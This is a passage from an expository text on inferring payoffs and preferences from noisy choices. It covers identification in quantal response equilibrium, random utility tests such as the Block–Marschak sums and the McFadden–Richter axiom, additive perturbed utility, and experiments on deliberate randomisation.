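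In their simulations, Liao and colleagues drew between a thousand and a million rounds of play from games with known payoffs. In a game with two weights that met the rank condition, the estimates approached the true payoffs at about the predicted rate. In a game with six weights that didn't meet it, the estimates did not approach the true payoffs, however many rounds they drew. The equilibrium calculated from the wrong payoffs still approached the true equilibrium. An observer therefore can't check recovered payoffs by seeing whether they reproduce the behaviour in the same game.

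Payoffs were also harder to recover than behaviour was to predict in the paper's test on Markov games, where the players' actions affect which game they face next. With ten times as many samples, the error in predicted behaviour fell by two-thirds, as a rate of 1/√N implies, but the error in the payoffs fell by only 41 per cent, from 2.46 to 1.44. The theorem guarantees the faster rate for the feasible set as a whole, whereas the simulation used one member of the estimated set.

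### When the observer doesn't know the temperature

Liao and colleagues take the temperature as given, and an observer of real players usually can't. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, address this problem for the same class of zero-sum games. They write the equations as

$$X\theta=\tau y$$

where X contains the coefficients, which the observer calculates from the frequencies and the features, and y contains the log ratios. As with a single logit agent, the frequencies determine only the ratio of θ to τ, so careful players with little at stake behave exactly like erratic players with a lot at stake.

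In the x-game, Column's known payoffs of 0 and 1 made it possible to separate the payoffs from the temperature τ. Virk and colleagues do this by assuming that the length of the vector of weights, √(Σθₖ²), is a known constant C. The observer finds the ratio θ/τ by least squares, then chooses the τ that gives θ length C. This has a unique answer exactly when the rank condition holds and at least one player does not choose uniformly. If both players chose uniformly and the rank condition held, the only solution would be θ/τ = 0, and no finite τ would give θ length C.

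They prove that, with N rounds and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the errors in the weights and in the temperature are both at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{(m+n)\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

provided that no action's probability falls below some fixed minimum. In simulated games with ten actions each, the errors shrank at almost exactly this rate.

Virk and colleagues also compared their method with one that takes the temperature as given. The true temperature was 2, the true weights had a length of 1, and each trial had 10,000 rounds.

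| Method | Assumed temperature | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the temperature | None | 0.12 |
| Take it as given, correctly | 2 | 0.14 |
| Take it as given, too low | 1 | 0.50 |
| Take it as given, too high | 4 | 1.04 |

The large errors come almost entirely from the scale. Halving the assumed temperature halves every weight, so a weight vector of length 1 has an error of 0.5. Doubling the temperature doubles the weights, which gives an error of 1. Both mistakes preserve the relative sizes of the weights, which show what the players care about most.

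As Virk and colleagues stress, their method does about as well without knowing the temperature as one that is given the true temperature. But their method was given the correct length of the weights, which is equivalent information. When they gave it a wrong length, from a tenth to ten times the true one, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor and the relative weights stayed accurate. So the normalisation works best as a choice of units, like setting the best outcome's utility at 1 and the worst at 0. An observer who wants to know how much is at stake, or how careful the players are, has to learn one of these in some other way.

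### Why a good fit may mean nothing

All these results depend on the logit rule. Haile and colleagues prove that without it, quantal response equilibrium places almost no restriction on behaviour in a single game. For any game with finitely many actions, any payoffs and any action frequencies that are all positive, there are errors with an average of zero that make those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. This is true even if the errors must be independent across actions, and also if they may be dependent but must each have the same distribution.

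The x-game shows how easy this is. Row plays Top 60 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 45 per cent of the time, as before, but now let x be 0.5. Row's expected payoff is then 0.225 from Top and 0.55 from Bottom, so Top is clearly worse. Suppose that an error adds 0.4 to Top in 60 per cent of rounds and subtracts 0.6 in the other 40 per cent. It averages zero, and Top looks better in exactly 60 per cent of rounds. For Column, an error that adds 0.55 to Left in 45 per cent of rounds and subtracts 0.45 in the rest produces the required 45 per cent. The same frequencies that gave x = 2.12 under the logit rule are therefore compatible with x = 0.5. (McKelvey and Palfrey require errors that vary continuously, but Haile and colleagues show that smooth versions work as well.)

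If any payoffs can produce any behaviour, an observer who doesn't know the payoffs can learn nothing about them from behaviour in one game. Haile and colleagues point out that this is worse than an ordinary failure of identification, where the feasible set at least excludes some payoffs.

Haile and colleagues take this as an objection to counting a good fit in one game as evidence for quantal response equilibrium, not as an objection to the model itself. The logit version makes testable predictions, but their strength depends on the game. A player with three actions has two independent frequencies, and the logit model has to match both with a single temperature, which rules out many combinations. In one of McKelvey and Palfrey's games, however, an action is so unattractive that noisy players almost never take it once the temperature is reasonably low. The logit model then allows nearly any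 split between the player's other two actions, as long as the better one is at least as frequent. Haile and colleagues recommend working out the full range of behaviour the model allows in a game before drawing any conclusion from its fit.

### Ruling out perverse errors

Goeree and colleagues wrote in response to an earlier version of this argument. In their view, the errors that Haile and colleagues construct are perverse, and we can exclude them without going all the way back to the logit rule. They define a *regular* quantal response equilibrium by four conditions on how a player's action probabilities depend on expected payoffs:

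- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs have higher probabilities.

Row plays Top 60 per cent of the time, so the last condition, *monotonicity*, implies that Top must have the higher expected payoff. This means that 0.45x is more than 0.55, so x is more than 1.22, which excludes x = 0.5. There is no upper limit, because x could be very large if Row is very noisy. Getting the exact logit estimate of 2.12 requires a much stronger assumption than monotonicity.

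Goeree and colleagues show that these conditions can rule out many patterns of play. In their version of matching pennies, Row gets 9 for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. Column gets −1 in the first two cases and 1 otherwise. If Row played Up less than half the time, Column would play Left more than half the time. Up would then be Row's better action, so Row would have to play it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Row must therefore play Up at least half the time, which requires Column to play Left between one-sixth and one-half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies meet these limits. The logit rule allows the same pairs if each player can have a separate temperature.

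They also prove that the own-payoff effect follows from the four conditions. Suppose Row's prize for Up and Left grew but Row didn't play Up more often. Column would then have no reason to play Left less often, so Row would have a larger prize and at least as good a chance of winning it. Up would be more attractive than before, and Row would have to play it more often, which contradicts the assumption.

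Monotonicity can fail even with fairly ordinary errors. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the errors are normally distributed but vary far more for the worst option than for the other two. The worst option is then chosen fairly often, while the middle one almost never is, since it rarely beats the best. They know of no systematic evidence that people choose like this. Monotonicity is most likely to fail when a player understands some actions much less well than others.

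The conditions also leave open how probabilities respond to payoffs. With additive errors, as in the logit rule, only differences between payoffs matter, so a player is as likely to make a 25-cent mistake when choosing between pennies as when choosing between hundreds of dollars. Goeree and colleagues find this implausible and discuss an alternative in which errors multiply the payoffs. An action's probability is then proportional to its expected payoff raised to a power, so ratios matter instead. They report that this rule fitted choices better in experiments where the stakes ranged from a few dollars to several hundred. In the x-game, again with the same noise parameter for both players, this rule gives x = 2.77 for frequencies of 60 and 45 per cent, and those frequencies provide no reason to prefer 2.77 to 2.12.

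### Tests that use more than one game

If the errors are assumed to have the same distribution in every game, behaviour across several games can refute a model that would fit each game separately. Haile and colleagues call this assumption *invariance*. Under it, an experimenter can test the model by changing the payoffs and checking whether the choice frequencies change as the model predicts.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Let W(u) be the average value, including its error, of whichever action looks best when the expected payoffs are u. If u(a) rises slightly, W rises in proportion to how often the player takes a, so the action probabilities are the slopes of W. And since W is convex, the slopes have to satisfy a condition called *cyclic monotonicity*. For any sequence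 of games 1 to K, with game K + 1 meaning game 1 again,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_a p_k(a)\bigl[u_{k+1}(a)-u_k(a)\bigr]\le 0$$

For two games with two actions each, this means that if Top's advantage over Bottom shrinks, Top can't become more frequent. Suppose that when x is 3, Column plays Left 40 per cent of the time and Row plays Top 65 per cent of the time. Top's expected advantage is 3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.6. When x is 9, Column plays Left only 15 per cent of the time, so Top's expected advantage falls to 9 × 0.15 − 0.85 = 0.5, even though x has tripled. Row should therefore play Top no more than 65 per cent of the time. If Row played it 80 per cent of the time, no fixed distribution of errors could explain both games.

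Melo and colleagues applied the test to a series of laboratory matching-pennies games. They rejected quantal response equilibrium for the pooled data but could not reject it for more than half of the individual subjects. One possible reason is that people differ in how noisily they respond, and the average of many noisy responders need not behave like a single one. But the individual results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because each subject supplies much less data than the group, which makes the test more likely to miss violations.

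A failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Haile and colleagues note that many researchers estimate a new temperature for each set of payoffs, and that the best-fitting value tends to change with the stakes and players' experience. Such changes would violate invariance, but they wouldn't show that players ignore expected payoffs. The experimenter also has to assume that utility equals money. In 2003, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested quantal response equilibrium in matching pennies. They rejected the version with independent, identically distributed errors but could fit the data once they allowed for risk aversion.

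Haile and colleagues suggest another test, which avoids comparing different stakes by removing some of a player's actions instead. The player should then choose each remaining action at least as often as before. In most games the opponent would respond to the change, which would alter the player's expected payoffs and invalidate the comparison. But if the opponent moves second and sees the first player's action, their response to each remaining action should stay the same, and so should the first player's expected payoff from it.

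### Predicting play without choosing the payoffs

An observer who wants to predict play may not need to settle on one set of payoffs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) take this approach in *Computational Rationalization*, and also drop the assumption that players act independently. They use *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player receives an instruction from a shared signal and none gains by disobeying it. Correlated equilibrium can explain, for example, how two drivers at a traffic light each go half the time but never both at once. If they made independent quantal responses with the same frequencies, both would go in a quarter of their meetings.

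Waugh and colleagues assume, like Liao and colleagues, that payoffs are weighted sums of known features. They measure how far a pattern of joint behaviour σ is from equilibrium by its *regret*, R(σ, w), which is the most that any player could gain on average by following a rule such as "wait whenever the signal says go", if the weights were w. Since the observer doesn't know the true weights, Waugh and colleagues require the predicted behaviour σ̂ to satisfy

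$$R(\hat\sigma,w)\le R(\sigma,w)\quad\text{for every } w$$

Whatever the players care about, they then have no more reason to depart from the predicted behaviour than from their observed behaviour. The predictions that meet this condition form the *inverse correlated equilibrium* polytope, which always contains the observed behaviour and usually contains infinitely many other patterns.

Waugh and colleagues choose the prediction with the highest entropy among those that meet the regret condition. Like Jaynes, they use entropy as a rule for the observer. They show that, of all the predictions that meet the condition, this one has the lowest worst-case *log loss*, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens.

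The method can also predict play in a new game with the same features, such as a junction with a different layout. This requires the further assumption that any weights that give players low regret in the old game also give them low regret in the new one. Since this may be false, the method allows some violation but penalises it. Waugh and colleagues interpret numbers produced by the calculation as utilities, but the guarantees are about behaviour. Weights of zero can always explain the observed play, as they can under Nash play.

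Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, object that the utility-learning version of this method only imposes the equilibrium conditions on the observed frequencies and never fits an equilibrium distribution to the data. They also object to quantal response equilibrium because finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. That difficulty matters less for the methods of Liao and Virk and their colleagues, which estimate the payoffs by putting the observed frequencies into linear equations, without solving for an equilibrium.

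A more serious difficulty is that players may not know each other's frequencies. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues propose one model in which each player follows the logit rule but responds to the opponent's last action instead of the opponent's average behaviour. When two such players play the x-game with x = 2.12 and τ = 1, in the long run Row plays Top 56.3 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 47.1 per cent, compared with 60 and 45 per cent in the quantal response equilibrium. An observer who put 56.3 and 47.1 per cent into the equilibrium equations would estimate x at about 1.7. The observer could detect the mistake from the order of play, because these players' choices depend on the previous round, whereas choices in a quantal response equilibrium are independent from one round to the next.

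## Which patterns of random choice can a utility model not explain?

An experimenter can test a theory of noisy players by changing the prizes in a game, and a theory of a lone noisy agent by changing the menu of options. For any choice frequencies on a single menu, there is a utility function that fits them, but the same utilities must also fit the agent's choices when options are added or removed. With three options, the experimenter can offer three pairs and the full menu, which together give five independent frequencies. A logit agent has only two utility gaps (measured in units of the temperature), so its two independent frequencies on the full menu determine the other three.

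### Luce's rule and the red bus

In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that each option x has a fixed positive weight w(x), and that the probability of choosing it from a menu S is

$$P(x\mid S)=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}w(y)}$$

This is the logit rule with w(x) = exp(u(x)/τ). The denominator is the same for every option in a menu, so the ratio of x's frequency to y's is w(x)/w(y) in every menu that contains both. Economists call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, note that it characterises Luce's rule if all the probabilities are positive and the observer sees enough menus.

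An agent that follows Luce's rule and chooses A, B and C in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of trials must, when offered only two of them, choose A over B in 67 per cent of trials, B over C in 75 per cent and A over C in 86 per cent. The two agents in the first section that mixed deliberation with intuition had the same 60/30/10 split, but neither chose B over C in 75 per cent of trials, so neither follows the rule.

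*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) traces the standard counterexample to Gérard Debreu. A traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour.

| Menu | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and red bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| Red bus and blue bus | – | 50% | 50% |
| All three, by Luce's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% |
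| All three, more plausibly | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Under Luce's rule, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely to be chosen, so the car would lose a third of its passengers if one bus were painted another colour. The two buses would probably just share the passengers who already went by bus. An observer who applied the logit rule to the bottom row would then infer that the car's utility is 0.69τ higher than the red bus's, even though the traveller chooses each equally often when they are the only two options.

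### Random utility and regularity

A random utility model can explain the bottom row. The traveller ranks the car first on half of all trips and last on the other half, and is equally likely to put either bus above the other. The model allows any distribution over rankings that doesn't depend on the menu.

A random utility model rules out some behaviour. If a ranking puts A at the top of a menu, A stays at the top when other options are removed. Adding an option can therefore never raise the share of an existing option, a condition called *regularity*. An agent that chooses A from {A, B} half the time and from {A, B, C} 60 per cent of the time violates regularity, which can happen when the agent deliberately mixes. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a study by Iyengar and Lepper in which shoppers were less likely to buy anything when they had more products to choose from. If we count buying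 nothing as an option, this also violates regularity, because that option's share rose when the menu grew.

With three options, any regular frequencies fit some distribution over rankings. With four, regular behaviour can still be impossible to explain, as in this example:

| Menu | Share of A |
|---|---|
| {A, B} | 50% |
| {A, B, C} | 45% |
| {A, B, D} | 45% |
| {A, B, C, D} | 30% |

A's share never rises as the menu grows. But adding C to a menu of A and B lowers A's share by only 5 points, so in a utility model A must rank above B but below C in just 5 per cent of trials. The same is true of D. Adding both can therefore lower A's share by at most 10 points, from 50 per cent to 40.

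Henry Block and Jacob Marschak found the general form of this calculation. For each option x and each menu S that contains it, the *Block–Marschak sum* is

$$q(x,S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}(-1)^{|T\setminus S|}\,P(x\mid T)$$

The sum runs over every menu T that contains S, with a minus sign when T has an odd number of options beyond those in S. If a random utility model is correct, q(x, S) is the probability of drawing a ranking in which x beats everything else in S and loses to everything outside it. In the example, q(A, {A, B}) is 50 − 45 − 45 + 30 = −10 per cent. A probability cannot be negative, so no random utility model can explain these choices.

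Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that these sums are a complete test. If an observer has the frequencies from every menu and none of the sums is negative, some distribution over rankings produces exactly those frequencies. A diagram by Samuel Fiorini, which Turansick uses, shows why. Each ranking traces a different path from the full menu to the empty one, removing the top-ranked option first, then the next, and so on. The total probability of the paths that reach S and then remove x is q(x, S). At every menu in between, as much probability flows in as flows out. If no flow is negative, we can divide the flows into complete paths, and the size of each path's flow is the probability of its ranking.

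### A test that works with missing menus

Block–Marschak sums require data from every larger menu, which an observer may not have. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found an equivalent condition, the *axiom of revealed stochastic preference*, which works for any collection of menus. Write down a list of menus S₁ to S_M, repeating any of them as often as you like, and mark some of the options in each as a target set T. The axiom requires that, for every such list,

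$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(T_m\mid S_m)\;\le\;\max_{\succ}\,\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[\text{the best option in } S_m \text{ under } \succ \text{ is in } T_m\bigr]$$

where ≻ is a ranking and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. The left side is the number of targets the agent hits on average, and the right side is the most that any single ranking could hit.

Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 80 per cent of trials. Any ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices, so under any distribution over rankings the three frequencies add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.4, so no such distribution fits. If each frequency were two-thirds, the total would be exactly 2, and the agent could produce this behaviour by drawing the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability. Its majority choices would still form a cycle, even though each choice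 follows a ranking.

The four-option example also violates the axiom. The violation shows up with the targets "A from {A, B, C}", "A from {A, B, D}", "B from {A, B}" and "anything except A from {A, B, C, D}". The agent hits 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.1 of them on average, but no ranking can hit more than two. The Block–Marschak sum is −0.1, which is the excess with its sign reversed.

The axiom is necessary because an average over rankings can't exceed the best ranking's score. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, gives a short proof that it is also sufficient. The proof treats all the choice frequencies together as one point in space. Each ranking is also a point, with a 1 for every choice it makes and 0 elsewhere. Random utility can explain exactly the frequencies that are weighted averages of these ranking points. If the observed point lies outside the region formed by these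 averages, a flat surface separates the two. The slope of the surface gives a weighted sum of frequencies that is higher for the agent than for any ranking. Because every menu's frequencies add to 1, we can make all the weights positive without changing the comparison, then scale them to whole numbers. A weight of 3 means that the target appears three times in the list.

Only finitely many of the lists matter, but Stoye notes that finding them all generally takes too much computation. But when the data consist only of pairwise choices among up to five options, checking every trio as we checked the 80 per cent cycle is enough. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) shows that every Block–Marschak sum can be written as one of McFadden and Richter's inequalities but not the other way round, and that some of their inequalities are redundant even with complete data.

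### Additive perturbed utility

The entropy model has a different generalisation, in which the agent maximises

$$\sum_{x\in S}\bigl[u(x)\,p(x)-c(p(x))\bigr]$$

where c is a strictly convex cost function. With c(p) = τp ln p this is the entropy model and therefore Luce's rule. Other costs, such as the squared probabilities mentioned earlier, give different frequencies. Fudenberg and colleagues call this *additive perturbed utility*. Its content comes from using the same cost function for every option and every menu. If the cost could vary freely with both, the model would fit anything.

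At the optimum, when all probabilities are positive,

$$u(x)+\lambda(S)=c'\bigl(P(x\mid S)\bigr)$$

where λ(S) is a number for each menu that is higher when the competition in it is weaker. Since c′ is increasing, an option's probability depends on the sum of its own utility and the weakness of the menu. So the agent must rank the options in the same order in every menu. The menus must also have a consistent order. If A does better in one menu than in another, so does every other option they share.

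These two requirements aren't quite enough. The full condition, *acyclicity*, concerns lists of comparisons of the form "x from S is at least as likely as y from T", with at least one comparison strict. In no such list may the same options and the same menus appear equally often on each side. An example adapted from Fudenberg and colleagues satisfies both of the simpler requirements but breaks the full condition:

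| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | 47.5% | 42.5% | 10% |
| {A, B} | 52.5% | 47.5% | – |
| {A, C} | 57.5% | – | 42.5% |
| {B, C} | – | 52.5% | 47.5% |

Choosing A from {A, C} is more likely than choosing B from {B, C}. Choosing B from the full menu is exactly as likely as choosing C from {A, C}, and choosing C from {B, C} is exactly as likely as choosing A from the full menu. If we replace each probability with its sum of u and λ and add the three comparisons, both sides contain u(A), u(B), u(C) and the same three values of λ. The two sides are therefore equal, but the first comparison requires the left side to be larger, so no utilities and cost function can produce this pattern.

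Random utility can explain the same table because the frequencies are regular and there are only three options. The agent ranks C second in 70 per cent of trials and first in 10 per cent, so it often chooses C over either rival alone but rarely when both are available.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, if all the probabilities are positive and the observer sees every menu of two or three options, acyclicity is equivalent to additive perturbed utility. It is also equivalent to a weaker form of Luce's condition, which requires the ratios to be constant only after some increasing function f rescales the probabilities.

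This allows behaviour that Luce's rule forbids. Suppose c(p) = −ln p, and one option has a utility of 1 while all the others have 0. With one rival, the agent chooses the better option 1.62 times as often as the rival. With ten rivals, it chooses the better option only 1.10 times as often as each of them. The agent is therefore less careful about options it rarely chooses.

The extra freedom still does not let the model explain the bus example. If the traveller takes the car and the red bus equally often when those are the only options, the two have equal utility, so the model must give them equal shares in every menu.

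Additive perturbed utility also allows some behaviour that random utility rules out. With the same logarithmic cost, let the utilities of W, X, Y and Z be −1, 3, 0 and 0. The agent takes W from {W, X} in 19.1 per cent of trials. Adding either Y or Z reduces this to 17.7 per cent, and adding both reduces it to 16.1 per cent. The Block–Marschak sum is −0.2 percentage points, but random utility requires it to be at least zero. Detecting such a small violation would take over half a million trials on each menu, so an observer could easily mistake this agent for one with changing tastes.

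Even independent, normally distributed errors can break acyclicity. Fudenberg and colleagues compare two menus under such errors, one with one good option and six poor ones, and the other with two good options and one poor one. A good option is chosen slightly more often from the first menu (45.7 against 45.3 per cent), but a poor option is chosen more often from the second (9.5 against 9.0 per cent), so neither menu has weaker competition for both kinds of option.

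### Options that are hard to compare

Both Luce's rule and additive perturbed utility imply *strong transitivity*. If the agent takes A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must take A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, collects several experiments in which choices violate this condition.

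In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time. They picked a third, slightly larger rectangle 85 per cent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent over the one with a different shape. Strong transitivity requires at least 85 per cent in both cases.

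Unusually for preference inference, we know the right answer here. The difference in area is the same in both comparisons, but the logit formula estimates it as 1.73τ in one and 0.71τ in the other. Choice frequencies depend on how easy the options are to compare as well as on how much they differ in value. The same happens when subjects choose between things they want. Caltech students were evenly split between a safer lottery and a riskier one. They chose an improved version of the safer lottery over the original 95 per cent of the time, but over the riskier one only 78 per cent of the time. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls preferred call B to A in 63 per cent of trials and A to C in 84 per cent, but B to C in only 69 per cent.

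He and Natenzon study a model that divides the utility difference by a distance between the options:

$$P(x\mid\{x,y\})=F\!\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{d(x,y)}\right)$$

F is increasing and symmetric, and d measures how different the options are. They prove that pairwise choices among finitely many options fit this model exactly when they satisfy a weaker condition, *moderate transitivity*. In essence, A's frequency over C must exceed the smaller of the other two frequencies, unless all three are equal. All three experiments satisfy this condition. The drawback is that the observer must infer both distances and utilities from the same frequencies.

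### What a passed test identifies

If the choice frequencies from every menu pass the Block–Marschak test, they determine the distribution over rankings when there are up to three options, but may not when there are four. The two indistinguishable agents in the first section come from an example by Peter Fishburn. One agent draws the rankings ABCD and BADC equally often, and the other draws ABDC and BACD equally often.

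Fiorini's diagram shows where the information is lost. Both agents remove A and B first, in either order, which leaves {C, D}. Half the flow arrives there from {B, C, D} and half from {A, C, D}. Half then leaves by removing C and half by removing D. The data determine these four flows but not which incoming flow goes with which outgoing flow. Turansick proves that uniqueness fails exactly when two paths with positive flow throughout reach a common menu by different routes and later separate, as they do here.

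If the observer sees one of the two agents take A over B and then offers it {C, D} before its taste changes, the first agent always takes C and the second always takes D. The observer can therefore tell the agents apart from two choices made under the same draw of tastes, but not from any number of choices made under separate draws.

Turansick shows that choice data identify which rankings occur only when they also identify how often each one occurs. They identify neither for an agent that follows Luce's rule over four or more options, because all its Block–Marschak sums are positive. For example, suppose an agent chooses evenly from every menu made from the options A, B, C and D. It could be drawing with equal probability from all 24 rankings, from only the twelve that can be reached from ABCD by an even number of swaps, or from only the twelve that need an odd number.

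Models that avoid this problem have to leave out most rankings. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the share of rankings an identified model can allow falls rapidly to zero as the number of options grows. One well-known restriction, *single crossing*, assumes that the options have a known order, such as left to right in politics. It also assumes that the agent's possible rankings can be lined up so that each pair of options switches places at most once, always away from that order. This gives a unique answer, but the answer depends on the order the observer assumes. In Fishburn's example, the order A, B, C, D selects the first agent and the order A, B, D, C selects the second.

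A researcher can also choose one distribution by convention. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* cites Suleymanov's result that any data consistent with random utility fit exactly one *branching-independent* distribution. In such a distribution, once we know which options are at the top, knowing their order doesn't help predict the order of the rest. In Fishburn's example, the branching-independent distribution gives each of the four rankings a probability of a quarter, which is wrong for both agents.

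### How much of logit's precision is assumed?

The logit rule determines every utility gap up to the temperature, but the sizes of the gaps must come from the assumed form of the noise, because random utility with unrestricted rankings can fit the same frequencies without assigning a size to any gap. Turansick suggests that the logit rule is popular partly because its utilities are easy to identify.

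Suppose an agent takes A over B in 90 per cent of trials and B over C in 60 per cent. Every model below ranks A over B over C, but they disagree about the gaps:

| Assumption | Gap from A to B, as a multiple of the gap from B to C | Predicted share of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Logit (entropy cost) | 5.4 | 93.1% |
| Independent normal errors of equal size | 5.1 | 93.8% |
| Cost from squared probabilities | 4.0 | 100% |
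| Logarithmic cost | 10.7 | 90.8% |

The observer could test these assumptions by offering A and C together. A hundred trials would usually rule out the squared cost, because a single choice of C refutes it. Separating logit from normal errors would take nearly 6,000 trials, even if the observer already knew the other two frequencies exactly. But these two models also give nearly the same gaps.

With enough variety in the menus, the data can in principle determine the shape of the cost function too. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, if an additive perturbed utility model holds and the options are rich enough, the utilities are unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, and the cost function is unique up to the same scale factor and some terms that don't affect choice. "Rich enough" means that for any option and any two positive probabilities that add up to at most 1, the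 observer can find other options that produce those probabilities when offered alongside it. This requires infinitely many options, with utilities at every level. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that no real data set meets this condition, so some of the precision in any estimate from real data comes from the assumed cost function.

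## Is the randomness error, changing taste or a preference for mixing?

An agent that chooses A more often after another option is added to the menu violates regularity, so no random utility model can explain its choices. It may still have fixed preferences and make no mistakes. An expected-utility agent gains nothing by mixing, but Mark Machina noted in 1985 that an agent with other preferences over lotteries can prefer a mix to either option alone, and would then choose randomly on purpose.

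Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues turned this idea into a general model in which the agent's choice frequencies form the best lottery it can build from the menu. The agent cares only about the resulting chance of each outcome and places no value on randomness itself.

### An agent that hedges

Suppose an agent has two utility functions and doesn't know which to trust. It is cautious, so it values any lottery at the lower of its two expected utilities. (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss a version for money, in which the agent compares the sure amounts that each utility function treats as equal to the lottery.)

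| | First utility | Second utility | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A with 60%, B with 40% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If the agent takes A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected utilities are 1 + 3p and 7 − 7p. One rises with p and the other falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.6. The lower utility is then 2.8, compared with 0 for A alone and 1 for B alone.

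When the menu is {A, C}, the agent always takes C, because giving A any probability lowers the second utility. When B is added to the menu, the agent takes A 60 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C never, because A is useful to this agent only as a hedge combined with B. Adding B therefore raises A's share from 0 to 60 per cent, which violates regularity.

The frequencies also give the wrong ranking. If the agent had to settle on one option for certain, it would rank C first, then B, then A. But it chooses A most often from the full menu, then B, and never C.

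Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, in their model, an agent with continuous preferences violates regularity in some menu if it ever randomises for a reason other than indifference. Their model and random utility therefore overlap only when the agent has a single utility function and randomises between options it values equally. Additive perturbed utility also gives an agent a reason to randomise, but it always satisfies regularity.

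A violation of regularity doesn't prove that the agent is hedging, though. In some experiments, people choose A more often after the experimenter adds an option that is worse than A in every respect but not worse than B in every respect. A hedging agent wouldn't do this, because such an option can never be part of its best mix. An experimenter could also add a ready-made lottery that yields A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise. The hedging agent might take the lottery every time or keep mixing A and B itself, but its final chances of getting A or B would stay the same.

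### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, looked for deliberate mixing by repeating questions openly. Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries. In one of the harder questions, one lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability and the other paid 32, 45, 45 or 56, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. The students first answered each of ten questions three times, scattered among the others and without warning. Later, after being told about the repetition, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row.

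The experimenters paid for only one of these rounds, drawn at random, so the students couldn't build a portfolio by varying their answers. But a student who chose one lottery twice and the other once would in effect hold a random mix of the two, with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the first.

Agranov and Ortoleva assumed that tastes don't change within a few seconds and that people don't rethink a question they have just answered. On those assumptions, changing tastes and errors should produce variation only when the repetitions are far apart, whereas a student who wants to mix may vary in both cases. They found:

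| Behaviour | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Varied at least once when repetitions were far apart | 90% |
| Varied at least once when repetitions were in a row | 71% |
| Paid for a coin flip at least once | 29% |

Nearly all the variation came from four hard questions in which neither lottery was clearly better. The coin flip cost one token and let the computer choose between the two lotteries. An agent with changing tastes that always maximises expected utility would never pay for the flip, since it can't be better than the lottery the agent prefers at that moment.

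The students also explained their choices in a questionnaire. Two independent coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who had varied their answers in a row. Of these, 41 had done so deliberately, 6 had changed their minds and one was indifferent. Most of the 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the lotteries.

The result also holds for larger stakes and other kinds of choice. When Agranov and Ortoleva raised the stakes tenfold for 26 students at Caltech, half of them varied their answers. So did 34 per cent of 47 students choosing between earlier and later payments, and 42 per cent of 57 choosing how to divide money among three people. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found similar behaviour outside the laboratory. Applicants to German universities submitted several rankings at once, of which only one would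 count, and a significant fraction submitted contradictory rankings without any strategic reason. In their literature survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), Agranov and Ortoleva report that people who like to randomise in one domain tend to do so in others.

### Does a wish to mix explain ordinary inconsistency?

People may like to mix when an experimenter makes it easy, but their inconsistency at other times may have other causes. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, defend an older explanation, *strength of preference*, in which judgements of value are noisy, so a person's choices vary more when the options are closer in value.

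Agranov and Ortoleva had argued against this explanation because differences in expected utility predicted little once they accounted for whether a question was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that those data can't separate a question's difficulty from the difference in expected utility, because the lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in expected value in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. They also point out that the noise may be new on every trial, even when the trials are seconds apart. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule this out.

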